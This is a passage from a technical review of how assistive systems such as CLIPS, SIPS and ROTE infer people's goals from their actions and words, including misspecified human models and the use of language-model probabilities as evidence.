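Words may not correct the error either. If, after ten actions, the person says something that is ten times as likely under the right goal, the wrong goal still has a probability of 0.85. After 23 actions, the same statement makes almost no difference. A change of mind causes a similar delay. Someone who has taken ten steps of this strength toward soup has to take another ten toward salad before the two goals are equally probable.

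Short gridworld episodes hide most of the error this assumption causes. In its main tests, CLIPS was given only the actions up to the last instruction, so a small bias had little time to build up. People also have no habits in a maze they have never seen, and there are few sensible routes to a gem. A biased actor model has far more chances to go wrong in cooking, where the recipes used to test BALI took 23 steps on average.

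### What theory says about wrong models of people

Most of the theory on this problem comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function instead of choosing from a list of goals. A reward function gives a number to everything the person might do or bring about. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the model of the person are harmless. They assumed that the observer knows how the person behaves in every situation, so their results don't cover errors caused by having too little data.

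An observer who makes the Boltzmann assumption will provably infer a reward function with the right best actions if the real person takes the best actions more often than any others and takes every other action at least occasionally. The person's mistakes don't have to follow the Boltzmann formula. A wrong value of β is also harmless here, because it only rescales the inferred rewards. An observer who assumes that people are perfectly rational has no such guarantee.

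This condition helps explain why habits differ from slips. Someone who slips still takes the best action most of the time, but a habit can make a worse action the most common one.

Other errors can be serious even when they are tiny. Skalse and Abate measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the two are nearly unrelated. If the observer is slightly wrong about what actions do, or about how heavily the person discounts future rewards, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. A faulty PDDL description introduces the first kind of error. But these are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and limiting the possible goals to four gems rules out nearly all of them. The theorems therefore show that being nearly right about the person doesn't guarantee a nearly right answer, but not that CLIPS would fail with a slightly wrong description.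 A companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that inference of this kind is highly sensitive to a wrong model.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more optimistic. They also proved a bad worst case, in which a person differs very slightly from the model and the inferred reward is badly wrong. To get it, they had to make the person deviate at exactly the actions the observer happened to record, which is unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, they proved that

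E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · D

Here θ* is the true set of reward parameters, θ̃ is the inferred set, and the left side is the average squared error. D is the average gap between the person's real action probabilities and the model's, measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. The constant c is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to rewards. If a better model halves D, the limit on the squared error halves too.

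The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly requires that making chocolate more rewarding never causes someone who already prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues expected many natural biases to satisfy it, but they found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

Hong and colleagues' experiments supported the optimistic view. In three gridworlds, they simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated the chance of slipping in an unintended direction. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed near-optimal play would misjudge where they were trying to land. As the researchers moved the observer's model closer to the imitation of real play, the error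 in the inferred location fell, and they saw no sign that a small modelling error caused a disastrous error in the inference.

Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measured error, because two reward functions can be close by that measure and still rank all courses of action in opposite orders. They also point out that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which real data rarely provide. The Lunar Lander result is also a limited guide to goal inference, because an estimated landing site can be slightly off and still be useful, while a robot's choice from a list of gems is either right or wrong.

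*Human irrationality* (2021) tested how much inference suffers when an observer assumes Boltzmann behaviour but the person is irrational in some other way. In randomly generated problems and a driving simulation, this mistake hurt inference far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one gridworld example, a short-sighted walker heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to take into account. An observer who assumes Boltzmann behaviour concludes that the walker values the two rewards about equally. An observer who knew that the walker was short-sighted would learn very little about the larger reward from the same route.

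### People who plan a little at a time

The most developed alternative within inverse planning is SIPS, the 2020 algorithm behind the Block Words program. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wanted it to understand people who fail because planning is hard. SIPS assumes that a person acts as follows:

1. They search for a plan, but give up after considering a random number of situations. With the settings used in the main tests, the average is 38.
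2. They tend to explore the situations that look most promising. The probability of exploring situation s next is proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), where f(s) is the cost so far plus a rough guess at the remaining cost, and γ controls how random the search is.
3. They follow the resulting partial plan without reconsidering it.
4. When the plan runs out, or something unexpected happens, they search again from where they are.

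SIPS puts the randomness in the planning, so one bad plan can explain a whole run of bad moves. Suppose someone walks six squares the wrong way down a corridor before turning round. Each wrong step wastes two moves, one to take it and one to undo it. Under a Boltzmann policy with β at 1, the detour counts as six separate mistakes, with a combined probability of about three in a million.

SIPS can also infer a person's goal when they make a mistake they can't undo. In one maze, a player uses up a key on the first door toward the blue gem without realising that they needed to collect two other keys first, so they can no longer reach the gem. With exact costs, the Boltzmann policy in CLIPS would give that move an infinite cost, and therefore a probability of zero, if the blue gem were the goal. This would rule out the player's actual goal. SIPS infers that the player wants the blue gem, because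 a person who planned only a few steps ahead might well have opened that door.

In a pilot study with only eight participants, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with human judgments of ten maze runs, six of which were inefficient or failed. SIPS correlated at 0.89 with the average judgment, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann baseline. In one run, the player picks up a key that suggests they want the yellow gem, then turns back for another key needed to reach the blue one. People and SIPS switched their guess to blue, while the baseline still gave yellow a high probability. A Boltzmann policy makes it fairly likely that someone will undo their last move, so turning back was only weak evidence about the goal under the baseline.

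The accuracy tests covered four domains. The Boltzmann baseline estimated action values by repeatedly updating them across the whole domain, and often didn't get far enough to be useful. A second version had an unfair advantage because it had advance information about which situations would come up and concentrated on those. The table gives the average probability assigned to the true goal after three-quarters of the person's actions.

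| Domain | Possible goals | SIPS | Boltzmann baseline | Baseline with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Block Words | 5 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Intrusion detection | 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

SIPS was also much faster than the ordinary baseline outside the small taxi domain. In the maze, it averaged 0.86 seconds per action, while the baseline averaged 154 seconds.

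These figures are weaker evidence for the psychology behind SIPS than they may seem. The ordinary baseline failed largely because its calculations were too slow, regardless of whether the Boltzmann assumption is sound. At the same point in the task, the baseline version with advance knowledge ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS did in all four domains, though it gave that goal a lower average probability in all but the taxi domain. The inefficient behaviour in these tests also came from simulating the same kind of planner that SIPS assumes.

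A separate, more useful test used real behaviour from five people, who produced 30 runs each. After three-quarters of a run, SIPS ranked the person's true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in Block Words. On simulated behaviour that matched its assumptions, it scored 73% in the maze and 87% in Block Words. When the simulated person planned very differently, accuracy fell as low as 53% and 43%. SIPS was therefore fairly accurate for a few real people in two puzzles, but it still made many errors when its model of how someone plans was badly wrong.

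SIPS treats every flaw in a person's planning as the result of limited or haphazard search, so it can't represent a cook who always starts with the chopping board, however long that cook thinks. CLIPS doesn't model even limited or haphazard search, because it goes back to a Boltzmann policy.

### Predicting scripts instead of plans

People often act without planning much. At a crossing, most people wait for the green light and then walk, and a driver can predict this without knowing where anyone is going. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) built ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), which treats behaviour as a script of this kind.

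ROTE gives a language model someone's actions so far and prompts it to write short Python programs that would behave the same way. In the main tests it keeps up to 30 programs and weights them using Bayes' rule. Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the other actions, so one surprising move doesn't rule a program out. A program's starting weight is the probability the language model gave to its text, which tends to favour shorter programs. ROTE then runs the programs and combines their predictions of what the person will do next.

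ROTE can model a habit without having to find a goal that makes it efficient. If someone always patrols a room clockwise, ROTE can write a program that does the same.

Jha and colleagues first tested ROTE in a gridworld with coloured blocks, on ten programs they had written. Some programs patrolled in fixed patterns, and others planned routes to collect or move blocks. Ten people then acted out the same behaviours, following their own interpretations. The final test used Partnr, a household simulator in which language-model agents did chores. The table shows how often each method predicted the right action. In the gridworld, the methods had to predict several actions ahead, while in the household they had to predict only the next type of action. AutoToM uses a language model to propose goals and beliefs, then applies inverse planning.

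| Behaviour | ROTE | Language model asked directly | AutoToM | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs in the gridworld | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| People in the gridworld | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Language-model agents in the household | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

ROTE clearly did best, but it was still wrong about two-thirds of the time with people. AutoToM did no better than guessing in two of the three tests, so this comparison is weak evidence about well-built inverse planning. All the methods used small language models with 8 or 16 billion parameters, and AutoToM scored zero with two of the three models.

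Jha and colleagues also asked 25 people to predict the human players' next moves. Overall, ROTE was about as accurate as these people. It did better on repetitive behaviour, such as moving in an L shape, while people were much better at anticipating goal-directed behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. An assistant would often need to predict goal-directed behaviour.

Scripts take time to write but almost none to run, so the further ahead ROTE has to predict, the more time it saves over planning at every step. Its scripts also transferred to new gridworld layouts better than the other methods' predictions. But scripts can be too rigid. When Jha and colleagues required every program to switch between a fixed set of states, accuracy in the household fell, and they suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better.

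ROTE predicts actions, not goals, so it can't yet take the place of the actor model in CLIPS. A robot might correctly predict that someone will open the cutlery drawer and still not know how many forks they want. To infer a goal, it would need to know which scripts people use for each one:

P(action | goal) = Σ P(script | goal) × P(action | script)

A cook might have three ways of making tea, each with its own script, and the robot would add up the scripts' predictions. The robot could then recognise an inefficient routine as tea-making, but it would first need to learn how often people use each routine. ROTE has no speaker model either.

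### The case for assuming near-rationality

Despite these problems, near-rational models such as the 2009 maze model, CLIPS and SIPS closely match how people judge one another. People seem to interpret strangers in roughly the same way, and this works well enough to be useful. A robot that understood people as well as an ordinary bystander would already be a good assistant.

But a model's judgments can correlate highly with observers' judgments and still be wrong about the person observed, because the model and the observers will make the same mistakes if they share an assumption. The participants in these studies also watched short scenes in unfamiliar mazes, where they had little besides efficiency to base their judgments on. Someone helping a relative cook would also know the relative's habits, such as always filling the kettle first, whatever is for dinner.

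Testing with simulated partners makes the assumption look even safer. For example, BALI's simulated cooks made no mistakes, so its tests can't show what it would infer from a cook who forgot an ingredient. AssistanceZero is a partial exception, because its simulated builder drew on recordings of human play and real people then tried the assistant. It learned to predict people from examples, which takes a lot of relevant data but doesn't require anyone to specify how people depart from rationality.

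## Assuming that people describe their plans

The speaker model in CLIPS assumes that people speak to an assistant to tell it part of a plan they already have. This is reasonable for "Can you pass me the red key?", but it covers only a small part of what people say while they work together.

### From a plan to a sentence

The speaker model starts with a plan and produces a sentence:

1. The person decides whether to speak, with a fixed probability.
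2. If they speak, CLIPS runs the joint plan forward a set number of steps and lists what each party would do.
3. It keeps only the salient actions, meaning those that people are likely to mention. In the maze, these are picking up a key, handing one over and unlocking a door. In VirtualHome, only grabbing an item counts.
4. It draws a random subset of up to K salient actions, which becomes the command. K is 3 in the maze and 4 in the household.
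5. A language model puts the command into words.

The random subset was new in CLIPS. The 2023 program by Ying and colleagues assumed that the speaker mentions every salient action the robot would take in the best plan, so it could not explain well why someone who needed two keys would ask for only one.

The earlier program did have one advantage, in that it treated a person's decision to speak as evidence about their goal. It assumed that a person would speak with probability 0.95 if the plan required the robot's help and 0.05 otherwise, so any request was evidence against goals that the person could reach alone. In CLIPS, the probability of speaking is the same for every plan, so it cancels out. If a cook watched the robot reach for a pan and didn't object, CLIPS would learn nothing from the silence.

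### Following one request

In one maze problem, the person asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem. Suppose the plan for that gem has six salient actions: the robot picks up keys 4 and 5 and hands over both, and the person uses them to unlock two red doors. There are 6 ways to choose one action, 15 to choose two and 20 to choose three, which makes 41 possible commands.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues removed commands that people were unlikely to give:

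| Rule | Domain | Example of a sentence it leaves without a matching command |
|---|---|---|
| At most two types of action | maze | "Get the blue key, open the red door and pass me the green key." |
| At least one action by the robot | maze | "I'm getting the red key." |
| No chains of dependent actions | maze | "Pick up that key and hand it to me." |
| No actions by the person | household | "I'm getting the plates, can you get the glasses?" |

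If any two actions with the same key count as a chain, 12 of the 41 commands remain. CLIPS then replaces the names of particular objects with descriptions, so "hand me key 4" and "hand me key 5" both become "hand me a red key". Removing the duplicates leaves seven commands.

To interpret a sentence, CLIPS adds up the probabilities of all the ways the plan could have led to it:

P(u | s, π) = Σ_c P(u | c) × P(c | s, π)

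Here u is the utterance, s the situation, π the plan and c a command. Suppose the seven commands are equally probable. The language model gives "Can you pass me the red key?" a probability of 0.07 if the command is to hand over a red key, and almost zero for the other six commands. The likelihood of the utterance under this plan is then 0.07 / 7 = 0.01.

Suppose another gem needs only one red key. Its plan has three salient actions, and the same rules leave two commands, so the likelihood is 0.07 / 2 = 0.035. The request is 3.5 times as probable under the second plan because there are fewer other things to ask for. CLIPS would favour the red gem only if the person's movements outweighed this difference. In the actual problem, CLIPS fetched both keys.

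### How many commands there are

The number of subsets rises quickly with the length of the plan and with K.

| Salient actions | Up to three per command | Up to four per command |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 41 | 56 |
| 16 | 696 | 2,516 |
| 20 | 1,350 | 6,195 |

Removing duplicates helps greatly when objects are interchangeable. The largest table setting in VirtualHome has 16 items: four plates, four forks, four knives and four bowls. If the order of the items doesn't matter, the 2,516 subsets reduce to 69 different commands. A recipe with 20 different ingredients and utensils has no duplicates, so all 6,195 subsets would remain.

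CLIPS has to do this for every hypothesis. With 624 possible goals and 20 different items in each plan, there would be almost 3.9 million goal-command pairs. Many goals would share commands, so a program could score each distinct command once and reuse the result, but the language model would still have to score thousands of commands for a single sentence.

The limit on K also prevents some commands from matching what the person means. When someone has put out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", they want six items, but a command in VirtualHome can contain at most four. CLIPS can still find the right goal, because a command for two forks and two knives is part of the right plan and fits the sentence well.

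The language model gives any sentence some probability under any command. When the command that matches "I'm getting the red key" is missing, CLIPS therefore treats the sentence as a strange way of making some other request.

### What people say besides steps

Much of what people say to a helper doesn't describe a step in a plan.

| Utterance | Why no command expresses it |
|---|---|
| "I want the yellow gem." | It names the goal instead of a step. |
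| "Let's have something quick." | It states a preference that several goals could satisfy. |
| "Don't use the blue key." | Commands contain only actions to take. |
| "No, the other one." | The speaker model has no record of earlier utterances. |
| "If that door won't open, try the left one." | Commands contain no conditions. |
| "Is there any milk left?" | It asks for information. |
| "My hands are full." | It gives a reason and leaves the request unstated. |

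CLIPS would still calculate a likelihood for each of these, but the result could be misleading. "Don't use the blue key" shares most of its words with requests to use that key, so a language model might find it more probable under plans that include the blue key. CLIPS would then treat the prohibition as evidence for the plans it rules out.

Some of these gaps would be easy to fill, for example by letting commands name a goal. GOOD, the shopping assistant by Ma and colleagues, already accepts such statements because it scores the person's words directly against each goal. "Something quick" would be harder to handle, since CLIPS would have to connect the phrase to how long each meal takes.

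The published tests reveal little about these gaps because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote instructions that mostly fit the model. One household instruction, "And I need the veggies for the stew", mentions the stew, but the matching command can list only vegetables.

HandMeThat, a benchmark in which a robot receives ambiguous household requests, covers a wider range. It has four levels, as described in *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026). At the first, the robot can take requests literally. At the second, it must infer the goal from the person's earlier actions, and at the third, it must also reason about why they chose those words. At the fourth, it can't resolve the request without knowing a lot about human preferences. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) looks for such preferences in a user's past behaviour, but CLIPS has no record of past tasks to draw on.

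### Whether the speaker has a plan to report

Even an ordinary request may not fit the assumption that the speaker has a nearly optimal plan for both parties and truthfully reports part of it. Ying and colleagues' version treats the person and the robot as sharing one mind. They acknowledged that this is odd, asking "Why communicate the plan, if everybody knows what it is?", but defended it as a useful approximation.

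Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had to loosen the assumption in both domains. In the maze, people might ask the robot to fetch a key that they could fetch more efficiently themselves. The best plan wouldn't include that request if every action cost the same for both parties, but the four sets of costs allow for it.

In the household domain, the best plan divides the work between the person and the robot, but the person might ask the robot to bring all the remaining items. CLIPS allows for this by running the plan forward as if the person could not collect any more items. It therefore uses different plans to explain the person's actions and their words.

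Both changes account for people who delegate more than an efficient planner would, but not for people who ask for the wrong thing. If a person needs a red key and says "blue" by mistake, the sentence matches no command in their real plan and becomes strong evidence for another goal. The actor model has a parameter, β, that allows for careless actions, but the speaker model has no similar parameter for careless speech. It also doesn't account for people who speak because they haven't made a plan, or who have an unstated social aim.

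### Choosing words to be understood

CLIPS draws on rational speech act theory, which treats conversation as a problem of inference for both sides. The speaker chooses words by considering how a listener would understand them, and the listener works backwards from that choice. *PleaSQLarify* (2026), which applies the theory to database searches, gives the speaker's rule as

P(u | m) ∝ exp(α · U(u, m) − C(u))

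where m is the intended meaning, U measures how well the utterance separates m from the alternatives, C is the effort of saying it, and α controls how strongly the speaker favours informative utterances. The listener multiplies this probability by the prior for each meaning.

CLIPS uses a simplified model of the speaker, who keeps requests short and mentions only important actions, but chooses among those actions at random. Suppose plan A needs a red key and a blue key from the robot, plan B needs only a red key, and the two plans start out equally probable. The person says, "The red key, please."

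| Assumption about the speaker | Probability of plan B |
|---|---|
| Any plan that needs a red key fits equally well | 0.50 |
| The speaker names a needed key at random, as in CLIPS | 0.67 |
| The speaker prefers the more informative key | 0.75 |

Someone with plan A who wanted to be understood would prefer to say "the blue key", because only plan A needs a blue key. If α is 1 and both phrases take equal effort to say, they would say "blue" twice as often as "red", so hearing "red" counts more heavily against plan A.

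The classical theory also has a narrower scope than CLIPS. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) points out that the theory deals with a single utterance in a static world. CLIPS connects each utterance to a plan that changes as both parties act.

### The cost of expecting too much

The stronger inference is better only if people choose their words, or actions, to be informative. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied what happens when a robot is wrong about this. A literal person just pursues their objective, while a pedagogic person acts to teach the robot what the objective is. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic.

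Suppose a robot is learning whether people may cross the grass, and it starts out considering "allowed" and "forbidden" equally probable. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. When the person takes the pavement, a robot that assumes the person is literal gives a probability of one in three that grass is allowed, while a robot that assumes the person is pedagogic rules it out completely. If the person was in fact literal and grass was allowed, the second robot is certain of the wrong rule.

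Milli and Dragan proved that, for any task in which the person and robot share the same payoff, the pairs rank as follows:

pedagogic robot, pedagogic person ≥ literal robot, pedagogic person ≥ literal robot, literal person ≥ pedagogic robot, literal person

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best possible partner for the kind of person it is designed for. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as a literal person would. Therefore, a robot designed for pedagogic people never does better with a literal person than a robot designed for literal people does with a pedagogic person.

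They then used recordings of 60 people moving through gridworlds with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe to step on or lost the player points, so a robot had eight possible sets of rules to choose from. One group of participants played only for their own points, while the other knew that a learner would watch and that they would also earn any points the learner scored.

The literal robot was more accurate with both groups, although its advantage with the people who were trying to teach was not statistically significant. One reason is that the pedagogic model better described only 70% of those who were trying to teach, while the literal model better described about 90% of the others. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which explained only part of its disadvantage.

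The pedagogic robot did no better with a model that predicted people's actions more accurately. Milli and Dragan showed with a small example that one model can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse for inferring what caused it. Developers therefore can't choose a speaker model only by how well it predicts what people say.

These results concern walking routes, and people have much more practice at choosing informative words than at choosing informative routes. Still, the results support the cautious design of CLIPS, whose modeled speaker doesn't search for the most informative request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the study when they warn against assuming too much strategic precision in people.

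A better assistant would learn how each person speaks. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with instructions for stacking blocks, such as "stack two blocks" with no colour given. The natural guess is that the blocks should be the same colour as the previous stack. One speaker left out details only when this kind of guess was right. For the other speaker, it was wrong for 8 of 12 incomplete instructions.

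The builder earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking a question. With the reliable speaker, the natural guess earns 10 points and asking earns 5. With the unreliable speaker, the natural guess loses 3.3 points on average and asking still earns 5, so a good builder would question only that speaker. Three language models from 2025 didn't do this. The table gives the average number of questions per 20 instructions.

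| Model | Questions to the reliable speaker | Questions to the unreliable speaker | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

In a separate test, GPT-5.1 and Gemini reported clearly lower confidence when following the unreliable speaker, so they had detected a difference between the speakers but didn't use it when deciding whether to ask. CLIPS can't learn such a difference because it uses the same speaker model for everyone.

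### Letting a language model propose the commands

Most of the commands that CLIPS lists have nothing to do with the sentence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested that a language model could instead read the sentence and propose a few commands that might be behind it. With N proposals, the likelihood is approximately

P(u | s, π) ≈ (1/N) Σ P(u | cᵢ) × P(cᵢ | s, π) / Q(cᵢ | u)

where Q is the probability of proposing each command. Dividing by Q corrects for bias in the proposals, as in the Block Words program. The same proposals can serve every goal, so with 20 proposals the language model would score the sentence 20 times, however many goals there were.

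The proposals have to be valid commands. Constrained decoding ensures this by blocking any next word, or piece of a word, that the grammar forbids. But this can distort the probabilities of the commands, as Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. Suppose the model starts with "unlock" 90% of the time and "handover" 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations after "unlock" are valid, but all of its continuations after "handover" are. Among valid commands, "unlock" should therefore appear about 8% of the time. With simple blocking, the model still starts with "unlock" 90% of the time and is then restricted to valid continuations.

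Loula and colleagues correct this with a particle filter over partly written commands. At each step, the filter multiplies a command's weight by the share of probability the model gave to valid continuations. Their tests include a task called goal inference, but they treat it as translating text into a formal language. A robot would also have to weigh the text against a person's movements.

The closest system to the proposed repair is LaBToM, described in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024). It evaluates statements about what a player in Doors, Keys & Gems believes, such as "The player believes that box 3 is empty." LaBToM can handle players who are uncertain or mistaken, whereas an earlier version, in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), assumed that the player already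 knew where every key was.

LaBToM translates each statement into a formal language using the method from Loula and colleagues, then checks it against the goals and beliefs that would explain the player's actions. For example, if the player needs a blue key and walks past a box without opening it, they probably don't believe the key is inside. LaBToM's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the best version of GPT-4o.

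With ten samples per sentence, even Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, translated 91% of 125 statements correctly, compared with 69% without the grammar. The choice of formal language mattered even more. Accuracy fell to 42% when the target language expressed every belief as a comparison of probabilities, although that language could express the same meanings. A wider command language for CLIPS would probably also have to resemble the way people talk.

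LaBToM keeps only the translation with the highest weight, whereas the proposed repair would weigh several. Its sentences come from people watching the maze, and it judges whether they are true instead of using them to infer the player's goal. It still goes through all 120 to 5,940 combinations of goal, belief and situation in each scene, which took up to 20 seconds per action. No published system seems to have used constrained proposals to infer someone's goal from their own words and actions.

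Such a system would have fewer commands to consider, but it would still have to estimate how probable each one is under a given plan. This is easy when a command is a random selection of steps, because the program only has to check whether the steps are in the plan. It is much harder for a warning such as "Don't use the blue key," because every plan leaves out countless actions and people mention only those they expect the robot to take by mistake. To estimate how probable the warning is, the robot would have to model what the person expects it to do, and CLIPS uses the joint plan to avoid that kind of reasoning.

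## Using language-model probabilities as evidence

A language model has to score the person's sentence for every command CLIPS considers. These scores determine which goals the sentence supports and how much weight it gets relative to the person's actions.

### From tokens to a likelihood

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. With the command and the examples in the prompt, CLIPS scores a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

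P(u | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × P(w₃ | c, w₁, w₂) × …

Here w₁ is the first token of the utterance u, w₂ is the second, and c is the command. The table uses invented probabilities for "Can you pass me the red key?"

| Token | Command: hand over a red key | Command: hand over a blue key |
|---|---|---|
| Can | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| you | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| pass | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| me | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| the | 0.85 | 0.85 |
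| red | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| key | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| ? | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Whole sentence | 0.07 | 0.0007 |

The sentence is 97 times as probable under the first command, entirely because of the word "red". Programs usually add the logarithms of probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, since the products soon become tiny. The log scores here are −2.6 and −7.2, and each unit of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

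A language model assigns a probability to an exact string of words, not to its meaning. "Pass me the red key" and "Could you hand me the red key?" make the same request but would get different scores. Each extra token lowers the score, and a rare word lowers it a lot. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) describes how this affects a model's choice between answers. Different phrasings of an idea split its probability, so the most probable string may not express the most probable idea.

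A string's probability also depends on how often people want to express its meaning. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". They attribute this to how rarely people write about more than one moon. They argue that string probabilities are still informative when the two strings are closely matched, because the probability of the message then largely cancels out of the comparison. Their tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese supported this.

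CLIPS makes an even closer comparison, since it scores the same sentence under different commands, and anything that affects every command equally cancels out.

However, small errors that depend on the command don't cancel, and a longer sentence can contain more of them. Suppose someone surrounds a request with 20 tokens of small talk, and the model makes each of these 5% too probable under the wrong command. Together, these errors favour that command by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7 to 1. A rare word such as "scarlet" causes a different problem. Its probability is tiny under either command, so a small absolute error in one can greatly change the ratio between them.

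### Calibration and correct ratios

Researchers usually judge a language model's probabilities by their calibration. When a well-calibrated model is 70% confident in its answers, about 70% of them are right. Bayes' rule instead requires the ratio of likelihoods between hypotheses to be correct.

Good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for inferring the right goal. Suppose half of all requests in a maze are for red keys and half are for blue ones. A model that ignored the command and always gave "red" and "blue" 50% each would be perfectly calibrated, but it would assign a request the same probability under either command. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so the request would provide no evidence about the goal. A model whose only error was to make every sentence a thousand times too improbable, whatever the command, would be badly calibrated but would still produce the right posterior.

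The size of the ratio matters because CLIPS multiplies it by evidence from the person's actions. Suppose two goals start out equally probable, and the sentence has a log score of −12 under goal A and −16 under goal B. The words favour A by e⁴, or about 55 to 1. If the actions favour B by 10 to 1, the combined odds are 5.5 to 1 for A, or a probability of 0.85. A model with flatter probabilities might give log scores half as large. The words would then favour A by only 7.4 to 1, and A's probability would fall to 0.42, making B the more probable goal even though the person said and did the same things.

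| Log scores for A and B | Words favour A by | Probability of A, words alone | Probability of A, words and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| −24 and −32 | 2,981 to 1 | 0.9997 | 0.997 |
| −12 and −16 | 55 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| −6 and −8 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| −3 and −4 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.21 |

With words alone, A stays ahead in every row. An assistant that only listens can therefore pick the right goal as long as the model ranks the goals correctly, but one that also watches actions needs the differences between log scores to be about the right size. In this example, B overtakes A once the log scores shrink below 58% of their original size.

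### The models CLIPS used

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used two OpenAI base models, curie (6.7 billion parameters) in the maze and davinci-002 in the household. They chose base models because these give more diffuse probabilities. Models trained further on instructions or human preferences can be overconfident and concentrate probability on a few phrasings.

The baseline that interpreted instructions literally had to choose among many more commands, so the researchers wanted a model that concentrated probability on fewer of them. In the maze experiments, they used text-davinci-002, a fine-tuned model that put more of the probability on the commands that seemed intuitively right. OpenAI had withdrawn that model by the time of the household experiments, so they imitated it by running davinci-002 at a temperature of 0.5. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the outputs that were already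 most likely. At 0.5, differences between log scores roughly double, which would turn odds of 55 to 1 into about 3,000 to 1.

The sharper setting was meant to help the baseline, so it doesn't make the comparison unfair. But the researchers used their judgment to decide how sharp the probabilities should be, and the paper reports no check against recorded speech. CLIPS's high scores suggest that curie's ratios were good enough for short requests about coloured keys and doors.

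Nobody can now repeat the maze experiment exactly, because OpenAI withdrew curie on 4 January 2024. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expected davinci-002 to give similar results, but OpenAI scheduled that model to shut down on 28 September 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. The replacements OpenAI recommends, gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5-mini, are not base models. When OpenAI announced curie's retirement, it also said it had no plans to release new models through the interface that served curie. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' released code requires an OpenAI key, so anyone rerunning it would have to connect it to another source of probabilities.

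### What later training does to the probabilities

Recent evidence supports the preference for base models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models. They measured calibration error on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. To do this, they grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy within each group, so a perfectly calibrated model would score zero.

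| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Instruction tuning made the models more accurate but raised the average error by about 13 percentage points. Putting the questions in chat format added almost three more. In all three model families, the error rose less for the larger model.

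Base models can even be calibrated about the meanings of their answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question and had another model group those that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The share of answers in the largest group served as the answering model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated by this measure across several families and sizes.

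The researchers argue that training a model to predict text removes errors that are easy to correct. For example, a model that put 70% probability on one meaning but was right only 60% of the time could predict its training text better by lowering that probability. This argument holds only when the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely its answer is to have each meaning. As the theory predicts, calibration was unreliable in instruction-tuned models and when models reasoned step by step before answering.

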